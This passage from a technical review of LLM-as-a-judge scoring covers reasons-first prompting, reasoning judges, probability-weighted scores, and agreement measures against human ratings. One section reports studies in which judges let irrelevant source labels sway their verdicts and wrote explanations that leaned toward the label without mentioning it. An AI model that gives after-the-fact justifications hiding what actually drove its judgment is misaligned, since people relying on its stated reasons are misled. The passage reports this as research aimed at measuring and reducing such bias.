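GPT-3.5 was given only a general definition of each quality. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether reasons still help when the prompt already explains in detail what each score means. GPT-4o graded answers from BiGGen Bench in whole numbers from 1 to 5. The benchmark provides hand-written criteria for its tasks, with a description of each score, and reference answers that deserve a 5. The researchers removed the criteria, the reference answer or both, and ran each version with and without written reasons before the score. They sampled five scores per answer and averaged them.

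| Prompt includes | Correlation, score only | Correlation, reasons first | Consistency, score only | Consistency, reasons first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criteria and reference answer | .664 | .666 | .912 | .908 |
| Criteria only | .641 | .638 | .910 | .921 |
| Reference answer only | .570 | .591 | .818 | .909 |
| Neither | .422 | .487 | .833 | .896 |

Consistency here is Krippendorff's alpha across the five scores for the same answer.

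When the prompt included the criteria, asking for reasons made almost no difference to the judge's agreement with people. Without criteria or a reference answer, asking for reasons raised the correlation by .065. A likely explanation is that a judge without a rubric has to work out what a good answer would contain, and it can do this while writing its reasons. Adding the criteria to the bare prompt, without asking for reasons, raised the correlation by .219, more than three times the gain from reasons.

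Asking for reasons helps somewhat more when the judge's score is taken from a single response instead of an average. When GPT-4o always chose the most likely token, reasons raised the correlation from .378 to .466 on the bare prompt, and from .507 to .571 on the prompt with only the criteria removed. On the full prompt, reasons again made almost no difference (.636 without them and .635 with them). Averaging five samples raised both full-prompt correlations by about .03, so with a good rubric, averaging helped more than asking for reasons. Five scores without reasons also take far fewer output tokens than a paragraph of feedback, and Yamauchi and colleagues recommend averaging scores without reasons as the cheaper option.

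Asking for reasons made the judge much more consistent when the prompt had criteria but no reference answer. On another set, EvalBiasBench, which pairs correct answers with ones that tend to mislead judges, alpha rose from .647 to .869 under that condition. But a judge that gives every answer a 4 is also perfectly consistent, and this set had no human scores to show whether the judge's scores agreed better with people's.

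The same study tested how many of the five score levels a rubric needs to describe. Describing only levels 1 and 5 gave the highest correlation with human scores, though describing all five did almost as well. Consistency stayed high in every version. The researchers suggest that descriptions of the middle levels may matter less than rubric writers assume. But they measured correlation, so the result covers only how the answers rank. Describing level 3 could still move many answers from a 4 to a 3, which would change how close the scores are to human scores without changing the ranking much.

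Llama 3.1 70B, the other judge in the study, depended more on the prompt. When it gave reasons first, its correlation fell from .641 with everything included to .346 without criteria or a reference answer. The researchers did not test it without reasons, so the finding that a good rubric makes reasons unnecessary comes only from GPT-4o, using criteria written for the specific task. The general rubric in the first section describes five levels from poor to excellent, but not what a good answer to a particular question contains, so reasons may be more likely to help a judge that uses it.

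### Results for and against writing reasons first

Yamauchi and colleagues compared scoring with and without reasons. Two other studies compared giving reasons before the score with giving them after it, and their results conflict. In *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement*, Jia, Komma and colleagues (2024) had Falcon-7B-instruct, a small open model, rate user satisfaction from 1 to 5 in conversations from an internal Amazon dataset. The rank correlation with human ratings was .23 when the model wrote its analysis first and .10 when it gave the rating first.

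This is one of the few studies that also has evidence on how high the scores are. Jia and colleagues counted scores of 1 to 3 as unsatisfactory and 4 or 5 as satisfactory. By the human ratings, 59% of the conversations were unsatisfactory. The rating-first judge recognised all of the unsatisfactory conversations but only 1% of the satisfactory ones, so it must have given nearly every conversation a 3 or less. The analysis-first judge recognised 86% of the unsatisfactory conversations and 39% of the satisfactory ones. It therefore rated about 76% of all conversations unsatisfactory, which is still too many but much closer to the human figure of 59%.

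Here the judge gave higher scores when it wrote the analysis first, whereas GPT-3.5 and the June version of GPT-4 had given lower ones. Asking for reasons may therefore not correct inflated scores.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The analysis-first prompt listed four things to examine, including the user's goal and feedback, and the rating-first prompt did not, so part of the gain may come from this list. Both correlations are also low. When the same model was not asked for reasons, its ratings on Amazon's internal data had a correlation of −.02 with human ratings, so these results may not apply to a judge that can do the task.

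In contrast, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) found in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* that an LLM judge's scores agreed better with their own ratings when it gave the score before the explanation. They were studying ways of steering a language model towards or away from a topic, and used OLMo2-32B to rate the resulting texts from 0 to 2 on qualities such as fluency. The existing prompts they adopted had asked for the explanation first.

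The paper gives no figures for the original order, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The researchers also reworded the prompts so that 2 was always the desirable result, and it isn't clear whether both orders used the same wording. With the score first, agreement was good for toxicity (a linear kappa of .86) and for whether the text contained the topic (.78), but modest for whether it followed the instruction (.46). The texts were short, and a judge can probably make most of these simple judgments, such as whether a fragment mentions carrots, without writing out its reasons first.

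They also made the change to reduce cost. Because the score no longer depended on the explanation, they could leave the explanation out, cutting output from about 150 tokens per judgment to 10. For 100,000 texts, that is 1 million tokens instead of 15 million. If someone will read the judge's reasons, the judge has to write them anyway, so putting them before the score adds no tokens.

The studies don't support a general rule about whether the reasons or the score should come first. Their results are easier to reconcile if reasons help mainly when the judge still has something to work out.

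| Study | Judge | Comparison | Agreement with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Score only and reasons first | About equal with similar sampling |
| Chiang and Lee | GPT-3.5 | Score first and reasons first | No clear difference |
| Yamauchi and colleagues, full prompt | GPT-4o | Score only and reasons first | Equal |
| Yamauchi and colleagues, bare prompt | GPT-4o | Score only and reasons first | Better with reasons |
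| Jia and colleagues | Falcon-7B | Score first and reasons first | Better with reasons first |
| Macocco and colleagues | OLMo2-32B | Score first and reasons first | Better with the score first |

### Judges that reason before they answer

All the judges in that table are ordinary chat models, but many newer models reason at length before every answer. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this reasoning in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, using three small Qwen 3 models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. The judges chose the better of two answers in RewardBench, a benchmark with four categories. The table below shows the accuracy of the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters.

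| Category | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Without reasoning, with a rubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 93.2% |
| Difficult chat | 60.1% | 78.8% | 68.9% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 95.3% |
| Reasoning (mostly maths and code) | 77.1% | 96.1% | 78.5% |
| Average | 79.1% | 89.7% | 84.0% |

Reasoning raised the average by 10.5 points and took 1.8 times as much computation. Putting seven graded examples in the prompt raised it by 4.5 points and took over eight times as much computation as the plain prompt. Reasoning also made the judge harder to mislead. When the researchers padded the worse answer with extra words, the judge's verdicts were consistent 83% of the time with reasoning and 74% without it.

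The gain from reasoning was about 19 points for difficult chat and for maths and code, where working through a problem can reveal which answer is right, but only one point for ordinary chat, where there was little room to improve. For safety, a rubric helped more than reasoning, which fits the finding by Yamauchi and colleagues that written criteria can substitute for reasons. Even with reasoning, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below 50% on difficult chat and safety, no better than guessing.

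These are choices between two answers, so they can't show whether reasoning makes scores more accurate. A judge could get better at picking the stronger of two essays and still score both a point too high.

Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini*, did test scores and got a much less favourable result. They paired reasoning models with similar models that don't reason, and had both rate the SummEval summaries with the same prompts. The table gives Kendall's τ with the human ratings, first averaged over all four qualities and then for factual consistency with the article.

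| Judge without reasoning | Reasoning counterpart | Average, without | Average, with | Consistency, without | Consistency, with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | .399 | .351 | .331 | .565 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | R1 Qwen 32B | .393 | .355 | .449 | .540 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | R1 Llama 70B | .375 | .315 | .293 | .228 |
| GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini (high effort) | .346 | .337 | .430 | .242 |
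| Llama 3.1 8B | R1 Llama 8B | .228 | .174 | .312 | .251 |

The reasoning model had the lower average in all five pairs, though the gap between the two OpenAI models was very small. DeepSeek-R1 was far better than DeepSeek-V3 at judging factual consistency, and worse on the other three qualities. In the OpenAI pair, o3-mini was worse than GPT-4o-mini on consistency and better on coherence and fluency, so reasoning did not always improve fact-checking or worsen judgments of style.

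More reasoning barely changed o3-mini's average, which was .335 at low effort, .333 at medium and .337 at high. This is the cleanest comparison in the study because the model stays the same, while the paired models differ in more than their reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 is DeepSeek-V3 with further training, the three models named after R1 were trained on R1's output, and GPT-4o-mini is only presumed to be a counterpart of o3-mini. The extra training could have made a model worse at judging what people like in a summary, even if the reasoning itself did no harm.

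The judges also wrote longer reasoning for texts they scored low, presumably because those texts had more faults to discuss. For most of the judges, the length of the reasoning had little or no relation to how well their scores matched human scores, so long reasoning does not indicate that a score is reliable.

All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and few tests of 1-to-5 scores use the leading models of 2026. The audit of essay judges and the comparison of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 scales both excluded reasoning. In the study of creative problem-solving, having the judge organise its analysis in a table before scoring did not improve its agreement with experts. An earlier score in the prompt still influenced GPT-4.1 even when it analysed each criterion first.

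The suggestion in the first section that prompt order matters less for models that reason before they answer is an inference from how those models work. It would be easy to test directly by running the same reasoning model on the same human-scored texts with both output orders.

### Reasons that produce a score and reasons that defend it

Reasons written after the score can't be an account of how the judge arrived at it, though people often read them that way. Jia and colleagues found that Falcon's explanations did not always match the rating it had just given, while a prompt that asked for the analysis first produced ratings and reasons that agreed.

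Agreement between a judge's reasons and its score is limited evidence that the reasons affected the score. A judge may already be likely to give a 4 after reading the text, then write reasons that suit a 4 and print the 4. It might have given the same score without the reasons. One of AWS's prompts even describes the field before the answer as "Justification of the Answer".

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, looked for such after-the-fact justification by changing the labels on summaries, which should not affect a judge's verdict. Five open judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared two summaries of the same document, said which was better or that they were tied, and gave a short explanation. In most of the tests, both summaries were paraphrases by the same language model. The researchers labeled, for example, one summary as the work of a language model and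 the other as the work of an older program. They also swapped the labels, replaced them with an uninformative badge, or left them out.

A judge that relies only on the texts should satisfy

P(verdict | texts, label) = P(verdict | texts),

and its explanations should not change with the label either. Because the texts stay the same, the label must be the cause of any systematic change.

When swapping the labels left the verdict unchanged, the explanations still changed. The paper reports an average distance of .75 to .81 between the old and new explanations, on a scale from 0 to 1. That figure is hard to accept because, under the paper's formula, a distance of .75 requires a cosine similarity of −.5, which would be very unusual for two texts about the same pair of summaries. The number may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, which the paper also defines.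 Some rewording is also to be expected whenever the prompt changes.

When the verdict had not changed, the explanation still leaned towards the label in about 43% of cases for Mistral 7B and 25% to 35% for Llama 3.1 8B, but in at most 10% for the other three judges. The paper cites work by Turpin and colleagues that found something similar outside grading. Models used hidden cues to reach an answer and left them out of their written reasoning.

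Tapwal and colleagues also tried two remedies. In one, they told the judge to assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. This did little to reduce the effect of the labels, and it made the judges more susceptible to padding and a confident tone. The result doesn't clearly count against writing reasons first, because the printed prompt puts the verdict before the explanation. An ordinary model following that format would decide before writing any assessment.

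The other remedy, called Proof-Before-Preference, does put the evidence first. The judge writes notes on each criterion, quoting the passages that support them, and may not change the notes afterwards. It then scores each criterion from 0 to 5 using only the notes and adds up the scores to reach a verdict. The researchers tested the method by first showing the judges swapped labels and then revealing the true ones. The judges changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases with the plain prompt and in 5% to 22% with Proof-Before-Preference.

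Some of this difference comes from ties. With the plain prompt, the judges almost never called two equivalent summaries tied, so they had to pick a winner with little basis and could easily pick the other one later. With Proof-Before-Preference, they recognised 82% to 94% of the ties. None of the conditions asked for a second verdict without new labels, so it is also unclear how many of the changes came from just asking again. The study has no confidence intervals.

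The three possible verdicts limit what the study can show about 1-to-5 scores. A judge that strongly preferred the first summary and now barely prefers it gives the same verdict. A five-point score might have revealed that change, but not if both opinions rounded to a 4. The rates at which verdicts held or changed therefore don't carry over to scores. Proof-Before-Preference does produce scores from 0 to 5 along the way, but the researchers analysed only the verdicts and explanations and did not compare the scores with human ones. With scores too, though, a judge can attach quite different reasons to the same result, so plausible reasons are not evidence that the judge used them.

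Testing whether a judge's reasons affect its score requires changing the reasons while keeping the rated text the same. A researcher could delete the sentence about a missing event from the judge's analysis, let the model continue from the edited version, and see whether a 3 becomes a 4. If such edits never changed the score, the reasons would have no effect on it. Writing reasons first also tends to concentrate the score probabilities on one number. This suggests that the reasons have some influence, but the same pattern might appear if they only justified a score the model would have given anyway.

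The note-taking method from the creative problem-solving study comes close to such an experiment. The judge sees only another model's notes, so its score has to be based on them, and when the notes were poor, the scores had almost no agreement with the experts' ratings. In Proof-Before-Preference, by contrast, the printed prompt still contains the document and both summaries, and the judge is only instructed not to go back to them.

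## Reading a score from probabilities or repeated answers

A program can turn a judge's score probabilities into a score by taking the most likely value, drawing one value at random, averaging several draws, or computing the probability-weighted mean. The choice matters most when two neighbouring scores are almost equally likely:

| | Text A | Text B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of a 3 | 0 | .45 |
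| Probability of a 4 | .55 | .55 |
| Probability of a 5 | .45 | 0 |
| Most likely value | 4 | 4 |
| One random draw | 4 or 5 | 3 or 4 |
| Average of ten draws | about 4.45 ± 0.16 | about 3.55 ± 0.16 |
| Probability-weighted mean | 4.45 | 3.55 |

Both texts get a 4 if the score is the most likely value, but their means are 0.9 points apart. With one random draw per text, A scores higher about 70% of the time and the two tie otherwise. Averages of ten draws almost never tie, but they vary from one set of draws to the next. With more draws, the averages approach the means. Rounding both means to whole numbers would make the texts tie again.

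### Which error each choice minimises

Suppose p(k) is the probability that a person would give the text a score of k, m is the mean score under these probabilities, and s is the score the program reports.

- **Squared error.** The expected squared error is Σ p(k)(k − s)² = Σ p(k)(k − m)² + (m − s)². The first part does not depend on s, and the second is zero when s = m, so the mean is best.
- **Absolute error.** Raising s slightly brings it closer to every score above it and takes it further from every score below it. This helps as long as more than half of the probability lies above s, so the best choice is the median.
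- **Rate of wrong scores.** The chance that s is wrong is 1 − p(s), which is smallest for the most likely value.

Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs*, illustrate the difference with a short keyboard review. The model has to guess how many stars the reviewer gave, and its probabilities are .3 for one star, .3 for three and .4 for five. The errors work out as follows:

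| Choice | Score | Squared error | Absolute error | Wrong scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most likely value | 5 | 6.00 | 1.80 | 60% |
| Median | 3 | 2.80 | 1.40 | 70% |
| Mean | 3.2 | 2.76 | 1.44 | 100% |
| One random draw | 1, 3 or 5 | 5.52 | 1.80 | 66% |

The mean here never exactly matches a reviewer's rating, because nobody can give 3.2 stars. A random draw has exactly twice the squared error of the mean, because the draw varies as much as the reviewer's rating. For text A, the median and the most likely value are both 4. Reporting the mean, 4.45, instead cuts the squared error from .45 to .25 but raises the absolute error from .45 to .50.

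All this holds only if the judge's probabilities match how often people give each score. People would have to give a 5 to 45% of the texts that get the same probabilities as text A, and a 4 to the rest. If people gave those texts a 3 instead, the mean would be further from their rating than the most likely score would be.

Lukasik and colleagues found it useful to adjust the probabilities before averaging, which would be unnecessary if the probabilities were accurate. They raised each one to the fourth power and rescaled, which gives more weight to the most likely scores and would move the keyboard review's mean from 3.2 to 3.8. With PaLM 2, a Google model family from 2023, they then estimated the mean from 16 sampled answers. On sentence similarity from 0 to 5, the typical (root-mean-square) error fell from 1.078 to 1.028 for the smallest model and from 0.628 to 0.610 for the largest. They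 observed that the benefit tends to shrink as models grow, partly because larger models often put most of their probability on one answer.

### The mean against the most likely value

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) made the broadest comparison of the two in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They used GPT-4o and three smaller models to judge pairs of answers from MT-Bench and the four categories of RewardBench. People had preferred one answer in each pair. The judge scored the two answers separately, scored both in one prompt, or just named the better one, and did each with and without a short explanation before the verdict. It earned one point for scoring the preferred answer higher and half a point for a tie.

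The mean beat the most likely value in 92 of these 120 cases, including 33 of the 40 in which the judge scored one answer at a time. The next table gives accuracy for that setting when the judge used a scale from 1 to 9.

| Judge | Score taken from | RewardBench, with explanation | RewardBench, without | MT-Bench, with explanation | MT-Bench, without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Most likely value | 85.1% | 84.0% | 81.9% | 80.5% |
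| GPT-4o | Mean | 87.4% | 88.0% | 83.6% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Most likely value | 69.6% | 72.2% | 74.9% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mean | 72.7% | 79.3% | 78.7% | 81.5% |
| Mistral 7B | Most likely value | 60.4% | 62.7% | 59.5% | 66.2% |
| Mistral 7B | Mean | 63.8% | 72.1% | 62.6% | 74.0% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | Most likely value | 64.3% | 66.0% | 72.5% | 73.5% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | Mean | 64.6% | 75.2% | 72.1% | 81.6% |

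Most of the mean's gain over the most likely value comes from breaking ties. Without explanations, using the most likely value gave both responses the same score in 17% of RewardBench pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama. On those pairs, the mean was right 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. On the other pairs, the two methods were about equally accurate.

A finer scale did not eliminate ties. When Wang and colleagues widened the range to 1–99, ties by the most likely value fell to 24% for Llama but rose to 20% for GPT-4o. A likely reason is that the judge concentrates probability on certain numbers. On MT-Bench, after writing an explanation, GPT-4o gave each multiple of 5 an average probability of .036 and each adjacent number only .002. Using the rounded mean on this scale, GPT-4o tied only 3% of RewardBench pairs.

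The paper's closest test of whether scores are at the right level uses 1,000 answers from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which several people rated each answer from 0 to 4 on five qualities. For GPT-4o, using the mean instead of the most likely score reduced an error measure based on squared differences on all five qualities, but slightly increased the absolute error on four. For helpfulness, the squared-difference measure fell from 1.24 to 1.19 points, and the absolute error rose from 0.87 to 0.88. The derivation predicts this pattern, and the differences are small. With either method, GPT-4o's helpfulness score was typically almost a full point away from an individual human rating.

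If the probabilities themselves are informative, they should be more spread out on answers that people disagree about. In the same dataset, the rank correlation between the spread of GPT-4o's probabilities and the spread of human ratings was .24 for helpfulness and .36 for correctness, but close to zero for complexity and verbosity.

### How an explanation narrows the probabilities

When Wang and colleagues had judges score answers and used the mean, dropping the explanation improved accuracy in 30 of 40 cases, which included both scoring one answer at a time and scoring two in one prompt. Many of these improvements came from the smaller judges. When GPT-4o scored one answer at a time, dropping the explanation helped on only two of the five sets of pairs.

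The exception was pairwise choice, where the judge names the better of two answers. Explanations generally helped there, though not for GPT-4o on RewardBench. Prometheus 2 scored 75.4% on MT-Bench with an explanation and 33.4% without one, which is worse than guessing. The researchers suggest that comparing two answers is harder for a small model, so it gains more from reasoning than it loses from having less spread in its probabilities.

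That loss is large. On RewardBench, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score probabilities averaged .103 of the scale without an explanation and .039 with one, or 0.82 and 0.31 points on a scale from 1 to 9. With so little spread left, the mean is usually close to the most likely value.

A judge could write many different explanations of the same text, some of them more critical than others, so the total variance of its scores has two parts:

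total variance = average variance after an explanation + variance between explanations

Probabilities read after a single explanation show only the uncertainty that remains once that explanation is written. If a judge writes a critical analysis half of the time and then gives a 3, and otherwise writes a favourable one and gives a 5, its probabilities look certain in every run, even though its mean score is 4. Estimating that mean takes several runs, each with a new explanation. Wang and colleagues did not test this, and they tried only one prompt design for explanations in each setting, so their result doesn't show that averaging over many explanations would also be worse than using no explanation.

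### How often repeated scores differ and answers tie

Users who read only the printed score see this variation when they rerun a judge. In the experiment on preferred and rejected answers described earlier, Girrbach and colleagues had each of the 12 judges score every answer ten times at a temperature of 0.7. For the most stable models, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1 70B, 70–80% of the scores matched the judge's most frequent score for that answer, compared with 40–50% for Llama 8B and Prometheus 2 7B.

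Depending on the judge, 42.5% to 69% of the pairs of preferred and rejected answers tied on the 1-to-5 scale, and 23% to 48% tied on the 1-to-10 scale. GPT-4 had supplied the preferences, so people may also consider the answers in some of these tied pairs equally good.

Girrbach and colleagues tested three alternatives that need no sampling. The first is the probability-weighted mean on a scale from 0 to 10. The second is the probability that the judge says "yes" when asked whether the answer is good. The third is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict quality from the judge's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing the text). The table compares the first two with an ordinary printed score from 1 to 10. Accuracy is the average over ten sets of answer pairs, with ties in the printed scores broken at random. Correlation is the average over seven sets of reference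 scores from people or GPT-4.

| Judge | Accuracy, printed score | Accuracy, mean | Accuracy, "yes" | Correlation, printed score | Correlation, mean | Correlation, "yes" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4 | .74 | .80 | .76 | .59 | .59 | .52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .76 | .80 | .75 | .61 | .60 | .53 |
| Selene-1 70B | .78 | .82 | .74 | .63 | .64 | .52 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | .76 | .71 | .80 | .62 | .52 | .61 |
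| Qwen3 14B | .74 | .64 | .78 | .53 | .29 | .46 |
| Qwen3 32B | .75 | .57 | .80 | .55 | .16 | .52 |

For Phi-4, Llama and Selene-1, the mean was 4 to 6 points better at picking the preferred answer but no better at matching reference scores. The probability of "yes" matched those scores less well for every judge, probably because it was usually close to 0 or 1. Probes raised accuracy from .66 to .73 for Prometheus 2 and also raised it for Phi-4 and Qwen3 14B, but for those two they lowered the correlation with reference scores.

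The mean failed badly for the Qwen models. When the researchers used it to rank 22 answers to each prompt, Qwen3 14B's ranking had a correlation of −.15 with GPT-5-mini's. The paper attributes the failure to poorly calibrated probabilities, but tokenisation may be a better explanation. Qwen models split numbers into single digits, so a judge about to print "10" gives a high probability to the token "1". A program that reads only the next token would count an excellent answer as a 1, which could produce a negative correlation. Scales from 1 to 5 or 1 to 9 avoid this problem.

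The comparison also changes several things at once. The judges wrote feedback before giving the printed score but gave only a number when the mean was used, and the scales differed slightly. The gains for Phi-4, Llama and Selene-1 could therefore come partly from leaving out the feedback. Wang, Zhang and Choi changed one thing at a time, so their study is better evidence for the effect of the mean itself.

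### Random variation and constant error

Averaging repeated scores removes random variation but leaves any constant error in place. Suppose a judge scores a text b points too high on average, and its scores vary around that level with a standard deviation of σ. The expected squared error of an average of n independent scores is

b² + σ² / n.

If b and σ are both 0.5, the typical error is 0.71 points with one score, 0.55 with five and 0.50 with a hundred, and more repetitions cannot bring it below 0.50.

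This makes a few repetitions worthwhile. In the study by Yamauchi and colleagues, averaging five scores slightly raised the correlation with human ratings. But Sunkavalli notes that in the essay audit, repetition only made a biased estimate more precise, and that much of the variation it removed came from the chosen sampling temperature. Setting the temperature to zero makes repeated scores agree more but doesn't make them more accurate. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore measures a judge's agreement with itself separately from its agreement with people.

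Judges can be consistent with themselves and still disagree with each other. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges were 86% consistent with themselves at a temperature of 1, but different judges agreed on only 76% of verdicts. The averaged results still favored the first of two answers. A few runs are enough to measure how much a judge varies. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), judges repeated their 1-to-5 scores up to ten times, but going beyond three repetitions did not significantly change the measured reliability.

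Combining different judges can reduce constant errors if some judges are too harsh and others too lenient. *JudgeMoE* (2026) pools the score probabilities of several judges and learns how much weight to give each judge for a given text. Plain averaging would have helped little with the English essays in Sunkavalli's audit, where every judge was harsher than the human raters.

### When a provider hides the probabilities

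Some interfaces show probabilities for only the most likely tokens. Wang and colleagues could see only the top 20 for GPT-4o. That is enough for a scale of five digits, but on the 1-to-99 scale without explanations, the visible scores covered only about 90% of the probability.

If an interface doesn't show probabilities, a user can sample several answers at a temperature above zero and average them. Lukasik and colleagues tested this with Flan-T5, an older Google model, at a temperature of 0.5. For the large version, averaging sampled answers lowered the typical error on sentence similarity from 0.675 to 0.611. Computing the mean from the probabilities of 11 evenly spaced scores gave an error of 0.640, so sampling was at least as accurate in this test.

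The number of samples needed depends on the desired precision. For text A, whose scores have a standard deviation of about 0.5, the average of 25 draws has a standard error of about 0.1 points. Halving that error would take 100 draws. If the prompt asks for an explanation, each draw should include a new one, since repeating only the final digit would miss the variation between explanations. If the provider fixes the temperature at zero, repeated answers will be nearly identical, and averaging them will give little information about the probabilities.

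Another option is to ask the judge how confident it is. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) found that, for judges that reason before their verdict, probes on internal activations gave much better estimates of whether a verdict was correct than either stated confidence or repeated answers. But probes require access to the model's internals, which a provider that hides probabilities is unlikely to offer.

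### Training a judge to give a good mean

Ordinary training treats the five scores as unrelated labels. If the correct score is 1, a judge that puts its remaining probability on 5 gets the same penalty as one that puts it on 2. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, train a judge to write reasons and then penalise the squared distance between its mean score and the correct one:

loss = λ × (mean score after the reasons − correct score)² − log P(reasons and correct score)

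The second term keeps the judge able to write coherent reasons, and λ sets the balance between the two.

The training has two stages. The model first learns from reasons written by GPT-4, then writes its own reasons for the training texts. The researchers pair these new reasons with the original scores and use them to train a fresh copy of the base model. The second stage is necessary because the first model depends too much on GPT-4's reasons. On the training texts, its typical error was 0.12 points after reading GPT-4's reasons but 0.63 after reading its own. After the second stage, the error was 0.45 with either the training reasons or newly written ones.

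The table shows how Mistral 7B's scores correlated with reference scores, averaged over four test sets.

| Training | Score taken from | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, with GPT-4's reasons | Printed score | .557 |
| Squared error, without reasons | Mean | .623 |
| Ordinary, with the model's own reasons | Printed score | .521 |
| Ordinary, with the model's own reasons | Mean | .617 |
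| TRACT | Mean | .650 |

The third and fourth rows use the same kind of training, so the .096 gain between them comes from reading the mean instead of the printed score. Training for squared error added another .033. Averaging scores over several sets of reasons hardly changed TRACT. It improved the ordinarily trained judge, but not enough to match TRACT.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, go further by rewarding the model for finding reasons that lead to an accurate mean. A reward for the correct digit alone is the same whether the model gives a 5 a probability of .8 or .9, but this reward differs. Training Mistral 7B this way gave an average correlation of .679, compared with .632 for TRACT. The researchers also prove that if the probabilities are right, the mean gives the highest possible Pearson correlation, as does any shifted or stretched version of it.

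Using the mean does not always help after reasoning. For Qwen3-8B without REAL training, switching from the printed score to the mean raised the correlation only from .436 to .437. This is what we would expect if reasoning had already concentrated the probabilities on one score. After REAL training, the correlation was .670. Averaging ten runs of the trained Mistral judge raised its correlation only from .679 to .681.

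Even then, the Mistral judge's scores differed from the reference scores by 0.70 points on average. GPT-4 also produced the roughly 100,000 training scores for both methods, so a judge trained this way may learn how harshly GPT-4 scores as well as how it ranks the texts.

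## Checking a judge's scores against human ratings

To find out whether a judge's scores are a point too high, someone has to compare them with human scores for the same texts.

Agreement among LLM judges can't replace a check against human ratings, because judges can share an error. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared five judges of an AI coach for dental hygiene students. On six of seven criteria, two local judges, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, agreed with the commercial judges about as well as the commercial judges agreed with each other. But no dental hygiene expert had graded the coach's answers, so the study can't show whether any of the five judges was right. The researchers present the comparison only as a way to choose judges for experts to check later.

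### Collecting the human scores

The texts should cover the whole range of quality. A random sample of chatbot answers may contain mostly 4s and 5s, which leaves little evidence about how the judge scores weak answers. The clock-drawing study avoided this by using similar numbers of drawings at each level.

A judge's average error on an even sample can differ from its average error in everyday use, though. If a judge scores weak texts one point too high and excellent ones correctly, its average error depends on how many weak texts the sample contains. Weighting the error at each quality level by that level's share of the texts the judge will grade estimates its average error in everyday use.

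Several people then score the texts with the same rubric as the judge, without seeing the judge's scores or one another's, which could anchor their own. The next step is to measure how closely they agree, since that limits how closely any judge can match their ratings.

Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, had people rate 60 one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with maths teachers. Three of four trained evaluators rated each sentence on three criteria from 1 to 5. The reliability of a single rating was .49 to .55, depending on the criterion, and the reliability of the average of three ratings was .74 to .78. (Reliability here is an intraclass correlation, explained below.) The gain from averaging follows a standard formula, where r is the reliability of one rating and k the number of ratings:

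reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = .49, two ratings give .66, three give .74 and five give .83.

Noise in the human scores also limits the judge's correlation with them. If the raters' errors are independent, the expected correlation for even a perfect judge is only about the square root of the human scores' reliability. That limit is .70 for single ratings from this study and .86 for averages of three. A correlation of .65 would be close to the limit for single ratings but well below it for the averages.

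### Measures of agreement on ten texts

Suppose a person and a judge give ten texts these scores:

| Text | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Judge | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |

The judge scores eight texts one point too high. It scores the two best texts correctly, but their correct score is the highest on the scale, so it could not have scored them too high.

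- Exact agreement is the share of texts that get the same score from both, here 2 out of 10.
- Mean absolute error is the average size of the difference, ignoring its direction: 8 × 1 / 10 = 0.8.
- Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. Multiply each human score's distance from the human mean by the judge score's distance from the judge mean, add up the products, and divide by the square root of the two sums of squared distances: 12 / √(15.6 × 10) = .96.
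- Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, with tied texts sharing an average rank. It comes to .97.
- Cohen's kappa corrects exact agreement for chance. If someone shuffled the judge's scores among the texts, 22% would match on average, so kappa is (.20 − .22) / (1 − .22) = −.03.
- Quadratic weighted kappa uses squared differences, so an error of two points counts four times as much as an error of one. The average squared difference is 0.8, and shuffling would raise it to 3.2, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.8 / 3.2 = .75.
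- The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) divides the variation in the scores into differences between texts (1.33 here), a constant difference between the raters (0.31) and a remainder (0.09). The absolute-agreement version is the first part's share of all three, or .77. The consistency version leaves out the constant difference and comes to .94.
- Krippendorff's alpha also compares observed with expected disagreement, but it finds the expected value by pooling all 20 scores and pairing them at random. With squared differences it is 1 − 0.8 / 3.03 = .74. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings.

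Lowering all the judge's scores by one point shows which of these measures depend on a constant shift.

| Measure | Judge's actual scores | All scores one point lower | Affected by a constant shift? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact agreement | 20% | 80% | Yes |
| Mean absolute error | 0.8 | 0.2 | Yes |
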